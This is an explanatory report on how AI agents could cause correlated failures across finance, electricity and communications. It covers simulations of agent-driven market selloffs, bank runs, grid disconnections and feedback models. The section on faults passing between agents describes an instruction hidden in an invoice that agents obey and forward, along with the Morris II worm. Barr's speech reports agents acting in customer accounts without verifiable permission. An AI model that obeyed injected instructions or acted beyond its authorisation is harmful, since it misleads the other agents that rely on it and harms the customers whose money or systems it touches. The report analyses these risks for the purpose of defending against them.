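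The benefit of using different models also depends on the task. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) found that when OpenAI and Anthropic models recommended products, 95.1% of their failures were of a shared type, mostly because neither had found a brand. The paper acknowledges that different models complement each other better in mathematics and reasoning. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that coming from different developers is weak evidence that models are independent, because developers train on overlapping public text, sometimes start from the same base model, and test their models in the same ways. It recommends measuring the correlation between models directly, and again after every update.

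Using a variety of providers helps more with outages. If OpenAI's computers stop, Anthropic's will probably keep running, so an agent that can switch between them may keep working. Switching may also help after a faulty update, since two companies are unlikely to release the same mistake on the same day. The switch has to be prepared in advance, because instructions that work well with one model may give poor results with another.

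Even then, the two services may depend on the same infrastructure. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, made both ChatGPT and Claude unavailable to many users for several hours. An oversized file in Cloudflare's bot-detection system caused the fault. A firm that kept one of the two services as a backup for the other could have lost both.

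The backup can also fail because everyone needs it at the same time. On the morning of 4 June 2024, ChatGPT, Claude and the search service Perplexity all had outages. TechCrunch suggested that users leaving ChatGPT might have overloaded the other two, which is plausible but unconfirmed. If agents in four sectors switched within seconds, the surge could be much larger, and a backup provider would need a lot of idle capacity to absorb it.

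Using several models limits the damage from an attack that corrupts one of them, because the others stay intact. It doesn't protect against an attack on software or services they share, and agents on different models often use the same operating systems, open-source code and login services. A firm with three models and one login service would lose access to all three if an attacker disabled the login. The European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's financial system, warned in July 2026 about shared exposure through major suppliers and widely used open-source components (ESRB (2026)).

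## Agents that react to the same signals or pass faults to one another

AI agents can also cause a joint failure even when each works as its designer intended. If many agents sell shares when prices fall, their sales lower prices further and prompt other agents to sell. In other cases, one agent malfunctions and misleads the agents that rely on its messages. Both kinds of harm come from interaction, so a company that tests each agent separately may miss them.

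### How a falling price can feed itself

Suppose share prices fall by 1%, and this makes some agents sell enough to push prices down by another 0.5%. The second fall triggers more sales, which lower prices by 0.25%, and so on until the falls add up to 2%. In general, if each fall causes a further one *κ* times as large, an initial fall of *d* grows to

*d*(1 + *κ* + *κ*² + …) = *d* / (1 − *κ*).

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) uses this multiplier to describe synchronized selling. The *loop gain*, *κ*, rises in proportion to the share of the market that agents manage. It also depends on how many of them follow a rule to sell when prices fall, how much they sell, and how far each sale moves the price. The table uses an assumed increase in *κ* of 0.2 for every 5% of the market that agents manage.

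| Agents' share of the market | Loop gain | Total fall after an initial 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2 | 1.25% |
| 10% | 0.4 | 1.7% |
| 15% | 0.6 | 2.5% |
| 20% | 0.8 | 5% |
| 25% | 1 | No limit |

The last row depends on the assumption that doubling a sale doubles its effect on the price. In real markets the effect grows more slowly, roughly with the square root of the sale's size. The gain therefore falls as selling builds up, which tends to limit the cascade.

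This loop has already occurred in full with ordinary computer programs and fixed formulas. In October 1987, when investors had $60–90 billion under *portfolio insurance*, a formula for selling shares as prices fell, US share prices dropped by more than a fifth in one day. Economists still disagree about how much of the crash the formula caused, because prices also fell steeply in countries where few investors used it. In August 2007, investment funds with similar computer-chosen holdings all sold at once.

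AI agents do not yet seem to trade on that scale. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in a speech on 30 June 2026, *Agents of change*, that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this could change quickly. Private investors may be moving faster. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors in which 62% used AI tools for investment decisions, but the 62% includes people who only ask for advice and place their own trades.

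### A simulation of AI-managed savings

Kohli simulated a market in which AI agents, one for each client, manage part of the public's savings. Data on large-scale trading by such agents do not exist yet, so Kohli took figures from other sources. The share prices came from the daily returns of 20 large US companies between 1990 and 2022, rearranged in blocks to create new market histories.

1. It forms a view of each company. Of the variation in these views, 40% is specific to the client. Just under half of the rest is common to all AI models, and the remainder is specific to one provider's model.
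2. It updates the client's target portfolio when the client talks to it, which happens more often after large market moves.
3. It checks the client's risk every day. Half of the agents reduce their shareholdings when the market becomes volatile, and 30% halve them once the client has lost more than 15% from the portfolio's peak.
4. It trades immediately, and the agents' combined trades move prices.

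In the main version, agents manage 5% of the market and 80.5% of them use the same provider, which matches one provider's share of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026.

Kohli measured the part of each five-day market fall that the agents' own trades caused. In the worst 1% of cases, it was at least 1.4%. The figure was 0.6% when agents managed 1% of the market and 2.2% when they managed 15%. Kohli also simulated an older kind of automated adviser, with the same views, that reviewed each client only once every 21 trading days, on staggered dates. The AI agents caused losses 1.5 to 1.9 times as large, although the estimate for the main version is very uncertain.

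Annual volatility was 19.7% when the agents managed 15% of the market and 19.5% without them, so a regulator who watched only everyday volatility would hardly notice the agents.

Most of the damage came from agents selling at the same moment, and little came from the loop itself. Kohli also ran a harsher version in which price effects grew in proportion to sales, every agent had an automatic selling rule, and agents managed up to 20% of the market. The estimated loop gain was still at most 0.06, which would make an initial fall about 6% larger. A formula for predicting losses from the agents' combined trading worked equally well with and without the gain.

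The agents' effect also depended on how fast the market crashed. When Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with agents managing 10% of the market, the market fell 8.6 percentage points further than it did without them. In a replay of the slower 2008 crash, the lowest point was about 1.5 points higher with the agents, because they had sold early and started buying again before the bottom.

### When the number of providers matters

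We might expect larger market-wide sales if most agents use one model. Kohli calculates that, in the main version, the agents' views vary only as much as those of about two independent investors, however many clients there are. With a very large number of equal providers, the figure would rise only to 3.5, because different models often agree.

However, dividing the agents equally among ten providers did not measurably change market-wide losses. An agent that changes its view of two companies usually sells one and buys the other. When many agents share a view, they crowd into the same shares, which distorts those share prices but takes little money out of the market. The automatic risk rules do take money out, and they respond to the same price movements whichever model the agent uses.

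The number of providers matters much more when one provider's model makes a mistake. Kohli gave some agents a falsely pessimistic view of the market for five days and measured how far their reaction lowered prices.

| Agents that receive the false view | Fall they cause |
|---|---|
| All agents, 80.5% of them with one provider | 1.22% |
| All agents, divided equally among ten providers | 1.28% |
| Customers of a provider with about 80% of agents | 1.05% |
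| Customers of a provider with 40% | 0.67% |
| Customers of a provider with 10% | 0.19% |

More providers would therefore limit the damage from an error in one model, but not from a false report that every model treats as true. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House. US share prices fell by about 1% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly once the agency denied the story. A false signal that is harder to check could last longer.

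These results partly support Nagaraj and Lee, who want to limit shared dependence on any single model before problems occur. This would help protect against one provider's error, but in Kohli's simulation it would not reduce the sales that follow a real fall in the market.

The simulated agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. Kohli also leaves out investors who would soften a crash by buying shares the agents had made too cheap, and investors who could worsen it by selling ahead of the agents for profit. The percentages are therefore not forecasts for real markets.

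### Bank runs at machine speed

A run on a bank can also feed itself, because each withdrawal leaves the bank with less cash and gives the remaining customers a stronger reason to withdraw their money. In a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026, *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications*, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned that AI agents could speed up such runs. An agent might detect a better interest rate elsewhere, or signs of trouble at the bank, and move its customer's money without waiting for instructions.

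Bank runs are already fast without AI agents. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day. According to Banking Dive, US congressman Bill Foster told regulators in June that with AI agents the bank could have failed in seconds instead of hours. His claim is speculative and assumes that payment systems would carry out every transfer as fast as the agents requested it. But even a run that lasted an hour would leave very little time to arrange emergency loans.

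According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), Barr said that major banks had found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without permission that the banks could verify. He added that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading. Breeden likewise said that shoppers mostly used agents for recommendations and still made purchases themselves.

Both officials also worry about trading. Barr said that agents built on a few models with overlapping training data might react to news in the same way. Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) also reports his concern that self-learning programs could manipulate markets. Breeden argued that agents responding to the same trigger could amplify volatility, especially if their goals had drifted from those their owners set. Her concern about drifting goals goes beyond Kohli's simulation,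 in which every agent does what its client wants and ordinary risk rules cause the selling.

Breeden said the Bank of England was working with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, on simulations to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank had rejected a parliamentary committee's view that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach.

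### Brakes for a whole market

Breeden asked whether markets need new safeguards, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that could limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a crash. She raised this as a research question and did not propose a particular design. She also asked whether developers could build public policy aims into the agents' goals.

Barr's suggestions concern individual agents. The Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報財經新聞, 2026) reports that he called for customers to give explicit consent to specific actions and for technical limits on what agents can do. Requiring customers to confirm each large transfer could slow a bank run. These checks would do less in a share market where customers had already agreed to let their agents sell.

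US stock exchanges already pause trading when the market falls 7% in a day. Kohli's simulation includes a similar limit, but most of the falls the agents caused were far too small to reach it. Kohli therefore tested measures that act earlier.

| Measure | Change in the agents' worst-case effect on the market |
|---|---|
| Divide agents equally among ten providers | None |
| Spread each trade over five days | 24% smaller |
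| Give agents different risk limits | 52% smaller |
| Cap agents' trading at 10% of normal volume once it passes 20% | 35% smaller |
| Use the last three measures together | 63% smaller |

The cap applied on about 15% of days when used alone, which would be a heavy restriction, but on fewer than 1% when combined with the other two measures. The combination had no measurable cost for clients and cut losses by 59% to 70% when Kohli changed other assumptions, such as the number of agents or how far sales move prices.

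The best measure depended on the agents' rules. Giving agents different risk limits helped most when they sold in response to volatility, because fewer of them then reacted on the same day. Slower trading helped most when agents halved their holdings after a loss. Adding random variation to the agents' views made things worse, because they traded far more and their clients earned less.

A cap on the agents' total trading requires competing firms to share information. Kohli proposes that each firm add up its clients' trades and report only an encrypted total with random noise added. In the simulation with 10 million clients, this worked as well as exact figures. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered the cap on many days when it wasn't needed.

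Brakes can also encourage the selling they are meant to stop. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide trading halt, which closed the market early on two of its first four days. China suspended it within a week. Investors may have rushed to sell before a halt could prevent them from trading. Agents that can predict when a brake will apply might rush to sell in the same way, but faster.

### An electricity price that moves several sectors

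A similar loop could connect sectors through the price of electricity. Suppose a power station fails on a cold evening and the price jumps. Trading agents buy electricity contracts because they expect a further rise. Agents managing electric lorries charge them early for the same reason, and agents running data centres move computing work to a region where electricity is still cheap. Their purchases could raise the price further and spread the shortage to that region.

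People and ordinary software have already taken some of these steps. During the Texas crisis of February 2021, wholesale electricity prices stayed near their legal maximum for several days, and the power cooperative Brazos Electric filed for bankruptcy because it could not pay its bill. In August 2023, the bitcoin company Riot Platforms earned about $32 million in credits by using less electricity in Texas when the grid was under strain. The rest of the loop is conjecture, particularly the claim that AI agents in different sectors would together push the price up. Most lorries still run on diesel, so the link to freight is weak for now.

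Riot's response reduced the strain on the grid. A feedback loop amplifies a price rise only if the reactions that raise the price outweigh those that lower it. Suppose that, for every €1 rise, trading agents raise the price by another 30 cents and freight agents by 10 cents, while computing agents lower it by 20 cents by cutting their work. The gain is 0.3 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.2, so an initial rise of €100 grows to €125. If the computing agents have urgent work and can't cut it, the gain is 0.4 and the rise grows to €167. If they can cut twice as much, the gain is zero and the rise stays at €100. Linking more sectors to the price can therefore make it more stable.

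Agents can still strain the grid when they all save money in the same way. If 100,000 electric lorries, each drawing 50 kilowatts, start charging at the start of the same cheap hour, demand jumps by 5,000 megawatts. That is a quarter of the demand that Texas had to disconnect at the worst point of its crisis. Each agent has made a sensible choice, but the grid operator has to find that power almost at once. Staggered start times would help for the same reason that different risk limits help in Kohli's market. The grid could not pause as a stock exchange can, because it must match supply and demand continuously.

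*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes four patterns that could arise among AI agents in a smart grid, an electricity system in which software coordinates many producers and consumers.

- Trading agents could herd and make prices volatile.
- Agents could keep energy prices high without any agreement to do so, which economists call tacit collusion.
- Different kinds of agents could interact in ways that make the market chaotic.
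- Agents could develop ways of communicating that nobody had designed.

These exploratory scenarios show what might go wrong, not how often it would. The third involves agents that differ from one another, so greater variety among agents would not necessarily prevent it. Darius and colleagues warn that a mistake in a decentralised, AI-run grid could cause a widespread blackout. Volatile prices would cause one only if demand or generation also changed faster than the grid could adjust, as in the lorry example.

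### When a fault passes from agent to agent

A fault can also start in one agent and spread through the messages agents send each other. For example, an attacker might hide a harmful instruction in an invoice. The agent that reads the invoice follows the instruction and copies it into its own messages. A mistake can spread the same way, as when one agent wrongly reports that a port has closed and others repeat the claim without checking it.

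As with failures in coupled networks, whether a fault spreads widely depends on its branching factor, *R*, the average number of other agents that each affected agent affects in turn. If *R* is below 1, the fault stops spreading after affecting an average of 1/(1 − *R*) agents, but if *R* is above 1, it can spread widely. Nagaraj and Lee find that such a threshold governs contagion in a group of interdependent agents, and that the threshold depends on how the group is organised.

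Suppose 10,000 agents each send messages to ten others chosen at random, and a faulty message has a 20% chance of affecting its recipient. *R* is then 10 × 0.2 = 2. A fault that starts in one agent has about an 84% chance of spreading widely, and if it does, it reaches about 8,000 agents.

If the agents were instead divided into 100 groups of 100, each agent might still send messages to ten others, but only within its own group, and each group might have five extra links to agents in other groups. *R* is still about 2 inside a group, so a fault that takes hold there reaches about 80 of its members. Each outward link then has a 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% chance of carrying the fault to another group, where it has an 84% chance of taking hold. With five links, each affected group affects an average of only 0.67 others. A fault that takes hold in one group would reach about three groups in all, or some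 240 agents instead of 8,000.

With ten outward links per group, the average rises to 1.34, and a fault that spreads widely reaches almost half the groups. Dividing the agents into groups therefore limits the spread of faults only if few links remain between the groups, even though those links may be the most useful.

Using different models can also lower *R*. If half the agents use a second model on which the harmful instruction has no effect, *R* in the undivided group falls from 2 to 1. *R* falls less if the instruction also works on the second model. Nagaraj and Lee add that neither kind of separation removes the risk of a shock that hits every agent directly through a shared model.

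By the same calculation, sectors that are safe on their own can become unsafe when linked. Suppose that each affected agent in finance, energy, logistics or communications affects an average of 0.7 other agents in its own sector and 0.15 in each of the other three. Within any one sector, *R* is only 0.7, and an outbreak confined to that sector would affect about three agents. A regulator that tested only the financial agents would therefore conclude that they were safe. Across all four sectors, however, *R* is 0.7 + 3 × 0.15 = 1.15. A fault that starts in one agent would then have about a one in four chance of spreading widely, and could reach about a quarter of the agents in every sector.

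These numbers are invented, because no one has measured *R* for agents that work for banks, ports and power companies. The calculation also assumes that nobody intervenes. If engineers disconnect each faulty agent after it has sent half its messages, *R* falls by half. But they would have little time to do this if agents send their messages within seconds, so an automatic check on incoming messages might help more.

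### Agents that defer to one another

Agents can also influence each other without passing on a technical fault. An agent that is unsure what to do may copy the majority or trust another agent that sounds confident. Nagaraj and Lee show that the group then does more harm than the sum of the agents' separate mistakes, because each agent's behaviour depends on the others'.

In a simple version of this effect, 2% of agents would make a certain mistake without any outside influence. For every additional 10% of agents that make it, another 5% follow. The total share, *a*, is then

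*a* = 0.02 + 0.5*a*,

which gives 4%, twice the original share. If agents copy each other more, so that 8% follow for every 10%, the share rises to 10%. This is the same multiplier as in the market loop, with imitation in place of falling prices.

Nagaraj and Lee point out that agents might rely on each other more under stress, when information is scarce or contradictory. Many agents could then fail together even without a fault or outside shock common to all of them. A test under normal conditions would underestimate this effect because the agents would copy one another less.

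Persuasion can also bypass barriers between groups of agents. A company might stop agents in two departments from running each other's code but still let them exchange messages. An attacker who controls one agent could then use it to persuade an agent in the other department to make a payment or change a setting. According to Nagaraj and Lee, separating the technical connections no longer contains an outbreak once persuasion alone can sustain it. In the terms used above, lowering *R* to 0.5 for technical faults achieves little if *R* for persuasive messages is 1.2.

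Laboratory tests have shown that both technical and persuasive attacks can work. In 2024, researchers built a test worm called Morris II that spread between AI email assistants through messages containing instructions to pass it on. Kohli cites a 2026 experiment in which Na and colleagues attacked multi-agent trading systems by corrupting the agents in particular roles. Each test involved a single kind of application, so neither shows how easily a fault would pass from one company to another, or from a bank's agents to those that run a port or a power grid. That would depend on how many messages the agents exchange and whether the receiving agent can act on a message before anyone checks it.

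## Two-way dependence between AI, electricity and communications

AI agents cannot run without electricity, cooling and data links, and the companies that supply electricity and data links have begun to use AI in their operations. If neither side could work without the other, the two would be interdependent networks in the strict sense. AI's heavy dependence on electricity is well documented, but the grid's dependence on AI is newer, and operators mostly still have other ways to do the same work.

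### How data centres cope with a loss of power

Data centres house the computers that run AI models. Collins (2026), in *AI Infrastructure and Data Centre Risks for Canadian Financial Institutions*, cites a forecast that their worldwide electricity demand will rise from 82 gigawatts (GW) in 2025 to 219 GW in 2030, mostly because of AI. One GW could supply roughly 750,000 homes. The grid operator PJM, which covers a region from New Jersey to Illinois, already serves about 10 GW of large computing sites and expects up to 30 GW more by 2030 (PJM, 2026).

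Electricity supply may not keep up with demand from data centres. DiGangi (2026) reports in *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* on a study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator. In the study's worst case, PJM would be short of power on more than 13 days a year, over 100 times its planning limit. Data centres might then have to use their backup supplies much more often. Such a shortage would not be a cascade, because operators can see it coming and ration power.

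Those supplies work in stages. When the voltage dips, an uninterruptible power supply takes over at once. It usually runs on batteries, which need to last only until a diesel generator starts. Some sites instead use a spinning flywheel, whose momentum drives a generator until a diesel engine takes over. The cooling equipment needs backup power too, because tightly packed computers can overheat within minutes.

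After a brief dip, battery systems normally return to grid power by themselves, whereas staff usually have to switch flywheel systems back by hand. The difference matters little to the data centre, but the grid operator may lose a large customer's demand for hours.

### The Virginia disconnections

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a surge protector failed on a 230 kV power line in Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres. Automatic equipment tried several times to reconnect the line from both ends, causing six short circuits in 82 seconds. According to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, the grid's protection cleared each one in less than a tenth of a second, but the voltage nearby briefly fell to 25–40% of normal.

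The customers' own equipment disconnected about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand from the grid. Many of the data centres had a control scheme that counts voltage dips and typically switches the site to backup power after three dips within a minute. The site then stays on backup power until someone reconnects it. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW disconnected and did not return for hours.

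The grid then had more power than it needed. Its frequency rose slightly, from 60 to 60.047 Hz, and the voltage reached 7% above normal before operators brought it down. Neither increase was dangerous, but NERC warned that grid planners had prepared for suddenly losing large power stations, not for suddenly losing so much demand.

A similar event followed in February 2025, and a much larger one on 22 July 2026. PJM reports that at 07:56 a mechanical failure took another 230 kV line in northern Virginia out of service, and data centres using 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The loss of demand raised the voltage, which made data centres using another 1,099 MW disconnect. Total demand on the PJM grid fell by 3,779 MW, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. This was slightly less than the two losses combined, perhaps because some sites had already returned to grid power. Operators cut generation and restored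 the balance within nine minutes, less than the 30 minutes the rules allow.

The faulty line was a common cause of the first wave, which then set off a second wave 37% as large. If every wave had set off another 37% as large, the total would have reached about 4,700 MW, but the cascade stopped after two. A single event cannot establish a general ratio, which would depend on the equipment's settings and on how quickly operators lowered the voltage.

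This is the best evidence that computing and electricity can disturb each other, but it does not show that a failure of AI can cause a blackout. The data centres used their backup supplies as intended, no AI agent had to make a mistake, and the sites run websites and ordinary business software as well as AI.

The disturbance could grow with the industry. The July event removed demand equal to 38% of the 10 GW of large computing sites in PJM's region. The same share of 40 GW would be about 15 GW. A single fault would probably remove less than that, because it would affect only nearby sites and some new data centres will be elsewhere. But a loss several gigawatts larger than in 2026 is plausible if the equipment does not change.

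### Why so many sites disconnect together

In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, blames copied designs. Companies used the same designs at one campus after another, so thousands of devices react to a voltage dip in the same way, even if none of them is faulty. Switching to a battery costs a data centre almost nothing, while a crash can be very expensive, so each owner has good reason to choose cautious settings, and the grid operator has to deal with the combined effect.

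The remedy is *ride-through*, which means staying connected during a short disturbance, but this also lets the disturbance reach further into the building. Some sites need only different settings, while others need new equipment that can take years to design and install. Savalia wants the industry to help write the rules, which would benefit his employer, but his explanation of the 2024 event agrees with NERC's investigation.

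Regulators have started to require ride-through. A Texas rule took effect on 1 August 2026. In November, PJM asked the federal energy regulator, FERC, to approve requirements that would apply to computing sites of 50 MW or more from 16 January 2027 and give existing sites at least a year to comply. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC submitted its own proposal to FERC the same month. NERC's first set of rules was not due to specify which voltage dips a data centre must tolerate, and PJM expected those limits in 2027.

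Many wind and solar plants also used to disconnect during minor disturbances, and PJM adopted voluntary guidelines for them in 2019. This part of the loop is therefore an engineering problem with a known kind of solution, although data centres are growing quickly while the rules take effect.

### Where grids and networks use AI

Electricity companies use AI to balance supply and demand and to detect unusual behaviour on the grid, according to HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure*. OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* also lists control-system dashboards, real-time load management and, more recently, groups of agents that support human decisions. Phone companies use AI to find faults and to save energy by switching off radio equipment at quiet times.

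These uses create very different degrees of dependence. The durations in this table are rough judgements, not test results.

| What the AI does | Fallback if it stops | How long the fallback can last |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts demand, wind and solar power | Older forecasting software and more reserve power | Indefinitely, at higher cost |
| Predicts which equipment will fail | Regular inspections | Indefinitely, with more faults |
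| Advises a control room | Dispatchers decide without it | As long as trained staff are available |
| Changes power flows or network settings | Local automatic controls, then manual operation | Minutes to days, depending on conditions |

Only the last row comes close to a dependency link, and only if local controls cannot keep the equipment running. Generator speed controls and the relays that disconnect overloaded lines do not need a language model. Internet routers also keep forwarding traffic if a separate program that adjusts them stops.

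*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, is the strongest recent statement of the concern. The paper, which followed a year of research, describes AI as becoming essential to managing the energy grid, protecting communications networks and keeping transport safe. AI also needs power, water and telecommunications, so "the dependencies run both ways".

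Their main historical comparison is with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyberattacks they still struggle to contain. They argue that the stakes are now higher, because an AI error at a bank may cause only a needless fraud alert, whereas a failed AI control system at a utility could cut off power or water. The 1990s example shows how a useful technology can become hard to remove before anyone understands its risks. However, an AI forecast is not "essential" if older software can replace it.

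### Whether people could take over

Manual control is a fallback only if enough people know how to use it. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to replace human labour gradually and leave fewer chances for people to intervene. Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, fears that training could collapse even earlier, if employers merely assume permanent automation is near. If a utility loses a tenth of its trained operators each year and replaces none, fewer than half will remain after seven years. An equipment inspection would miss this loss because the manual controls would still be there.

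Operators would also need to take over from AI when the grid is hardest to run. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue that AI systems built for statistically predictable uncertainty struggle with cascading failures and crises beyond their training. They propose four levels of human oversight, matched to the difficulty of the task, the risk and the severity of an error. Otherwise, a dispatcher who supervises an AI tool on ordinary days could get little practice before having to run a damaged grid alone.

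Communications networks can also be hard to repair because engineers often work on them through the network itself. On 8 July 2022, a configuration error took down the network of the Canadian operator Rogers. More than 12 million customers lost service, and Canada's main debit-card network stopped working. Rogers's engineers also lost remote access to the equipment, because the network they used to manage it depended on the one that had failed. An AI agent in a distant data centre would have had the same problem. A separate connection for repairs would help both people and agents.

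### Following the loop through a long blackout

Suppose a storm blacks out a region whose grid operator uses a cloud-based AI service to plan repairs. The failure can spread through communications and AI and back to the grid only if the fallback at each step fails.

1. Data centres in the region lose grid power. Batteries cover the first seconds or minutes, and generators normally have fuel for about 12 hours.
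2. Communication lines between the control room and the data centres lose power. Their backup may last only a few hours, so the operator could lose the AI service while the data centres are still running.
3. The provider tries to serve the operator from another region. This can continue indefinitely if that region has spare computers and a data connection still works.
4. If it fails, dispatchers plan repairs with older software, printed procedures and telephones. They can continue for days if they have practised, though probably more slowly.
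5. Slower repairs prolong the blackout, more generators run out of fuel, and further data centres and communication lines stop. The process then returns to step 1.

A one-hour outage would rarely get past the first two steps of the loop, but one as long as the Iberian blackout could. The loop is therefore much more likely to delay recovery than to cause a sudden collapse, which makes it closer to recovery coupling than to the 2010 model of Buldyrev and colleagues. The loss of AI has not completed the loop in any known blackout.

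*SoK*, the 2026 survey of AI and infrastructure security, treats such cascades as an open question. One of its five research questions is how failures involving AI spread between infrastructures, networks and supply chains, and it says that "empirical evidence remains sparse". It also counts how many publications discuss each danger, but states that these counts do not measure how often the dangers occur.

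The survey's most important argument is that software can pass on a bad decision almost at once, while many physical failures take hours to spread, which gives operators time to respond. For instance, an AI tool that protects one part of a grid might react to a disturbance in a way that triggers a second tool, whose response makes the disturbance worse. The second wave in Virginia shows that automatic protection can spread trouble like this, but it involved ordinary devices. Whether AI tools would do so more often is conjecture.

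### The loop in numbers

Let *a* be the loss of grid service caused by losing one unit of AI service, and *b* the loss of AI service caused by losing one unit of grid service. If an initial failure removes a share *g*₀ of the grid's service, the final losses in the grid (*g*) and in AI (*s*) are

*g* = *g*₀ + *as*

*s* = *bg*.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

*g* = *g*₀ / (1 − *ab*).

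This is a two-sector version of the input-output model. The table starts with a 5% loss of grid service.

| *a* | *b* | Multiplier | Final grid loss | Final AI loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.09 | 5.4% | 4.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 8.3% | 6.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 17.9% | 14.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 5.5% | 0.5% |

In the third row, the grid's initial 5% loss reduces AI service by 4%, which reduces grid service by another 3.6%, and so on. In the last row, the grid relies on AI just as heavily, but a secure power supply for the data centres almost eliminates the feedback. The feedback depends only on the product *ab*, so a good fallback on either side is enough to contain this loop. A secure power supply would not protect the grid if the AI service failed for another reason, such as a faulty update.

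The value of *b* depends on backup fuel, spare computers in other regions and working data links. The value of *a* depends on how much work the AI controls, how equipment behaves without it and how skilled the staff are. Nobody has measured either number for a real grid. Grids still use conventional protection and human dispatchers, which suggests that *a* is small today. That would put most grids much nearer the first row than the third.

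Both numbers can change. If every data centre has fuel for exactly 12 hours, *b* is zero until the fuel runs out and could be 0.8 afterwards. With *a* at 0.9, the multiplier would then jump from 1 to 3.6, which a test lasting only an afternoon would not show.

Disconnecting data centres also removes their demand, which can help or harm the grid. During a shortage like the one in Texas in 2021, losing several gigawatts of demand would leave more power for everyone else. When the voltage is already too high, as it was before the Iberian blackout, the same disconnection would raise it further. A single value of *a* cannot describe both cases.

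The formula becomes unreliable as *ab* approaches 1, because small errors in *a* or *b* then produce large errors in the multiplier. With *a* at 0.9, raising *b* from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the multiplier from 3.6 to 5.3, and raising it to 1 gives 10. At *ab* = 1 the formula gives an infinite loss, which is impossible because a grid cannot lose more than all of its service.

Like other input-output models, the model also has no thresholds. In reality, batteries may absorb small losses completely, and a slightly larger loss may make a group of power stations disconnect. The full multiplier also includes an endless series of feedback rounds. In the third row, the initial damage and the first two rounds give a multiplier of only 2.2. If each round takes several hours, repair crews may stop the process before it gets much further.

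### When AI makes the grid safer

AI that predicts faults can prevent the initial damage. If it prevents a share *h* of that damage, the expected loss compared with a grid that uses no AI is

(1 − *h*) / (1 − *ab*).

This is less than 1 whenever *h* is greater than *ab*. With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.8, the AI lowers the expected loss if it prevents more than 8% of initial damage, which seems achievable for a good maintenance tool. With *a* = 0.9 and the same *b*, it would have to prevent more than 72%. As with other links that help in an emergency, the benefit depends on what happens when the AI fails.

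Average losses from power failures can stay almost the same even as ordinary outages become rarer and long blackouts become worse. Suppose a grid has 20 ordinary outages a year, each causing a loss of 1 unit, and one long blackout every 20 years, causing a loss of 50. Its average loss is 22.5 a year. If AI prevented 30% of the ordinary outages but none of the long blackouts, and made the loss from each long blackout 3.6 times as large, the average would be about 23. But in almost every year the grid's operator would see losses fall by 30%, and could reasonably conclude that AI had made the grid much safer.

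Faster repair could also help with the long blackouts. In the recovery-coupling example, the two networks never recover when the normal repair rate is 2.4 times the failure rate. If AI made repairs 25% faster, that ratio would rise to 3, and the networks could recover from losing up to 65% of their nodes. This works only if the AI stays available during the blackout, so a repair planner that can run on a control-room computer would be much more useful than one that needs a distant data centre.

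### Keeping the dependence small

Pendleton and colleagues want companies and governments to apply established safeguards for new technology in critical systems now, before AI becomes too costly to remove. Their argument extends *Cloud Reassurance* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2024), which warned, before several large outages, about reliance on a few cloud companies. Acting early makes sense even if the present danger is small, because keeping old software and trained staff costs a utility less than restoring them later.

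In the United States, responsibility for the other half of the loop is unclear. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) points out that no federal agency has the job of studying new risks to data centres and leading the response to an attack on them. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, wants the government to designate AI infrastructure as critical, partly to improve coordination with the sectors it depends on and serves. Designation could help a grid operator find out which data centres share a substation or how much fuel they hold, but it would not increase their fuel reserves.

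In *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky calls for companies to map and stress-test the systems that AI runs on. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report by the OT Cyber Coalition based on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, makes 18 recommendations for putting operational resilience at the centre of US policy on AI security. It focuses mainly on attackers who use AI against industrial equipment, but a plant that can keep running through an attack may also cope better with losing its own AI tools.

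For actions that are dangerous or hard to reverse, *SoK* recommends *bounded deployment*, in which an AI system has narrow permissions, people approve important actions, and engineers can undo changes and return to a simpler control method. It proposes judging these safeguards by the time from the first unsafe action until it is contained, including the time people need to understand an alarm and decide what to do. It also recommends exercises in which staff work with reduced systems. If a control room ran for a day without its AI tools and its staff recorded what they could no longer do, the operator would have a first real estimate of *a*.
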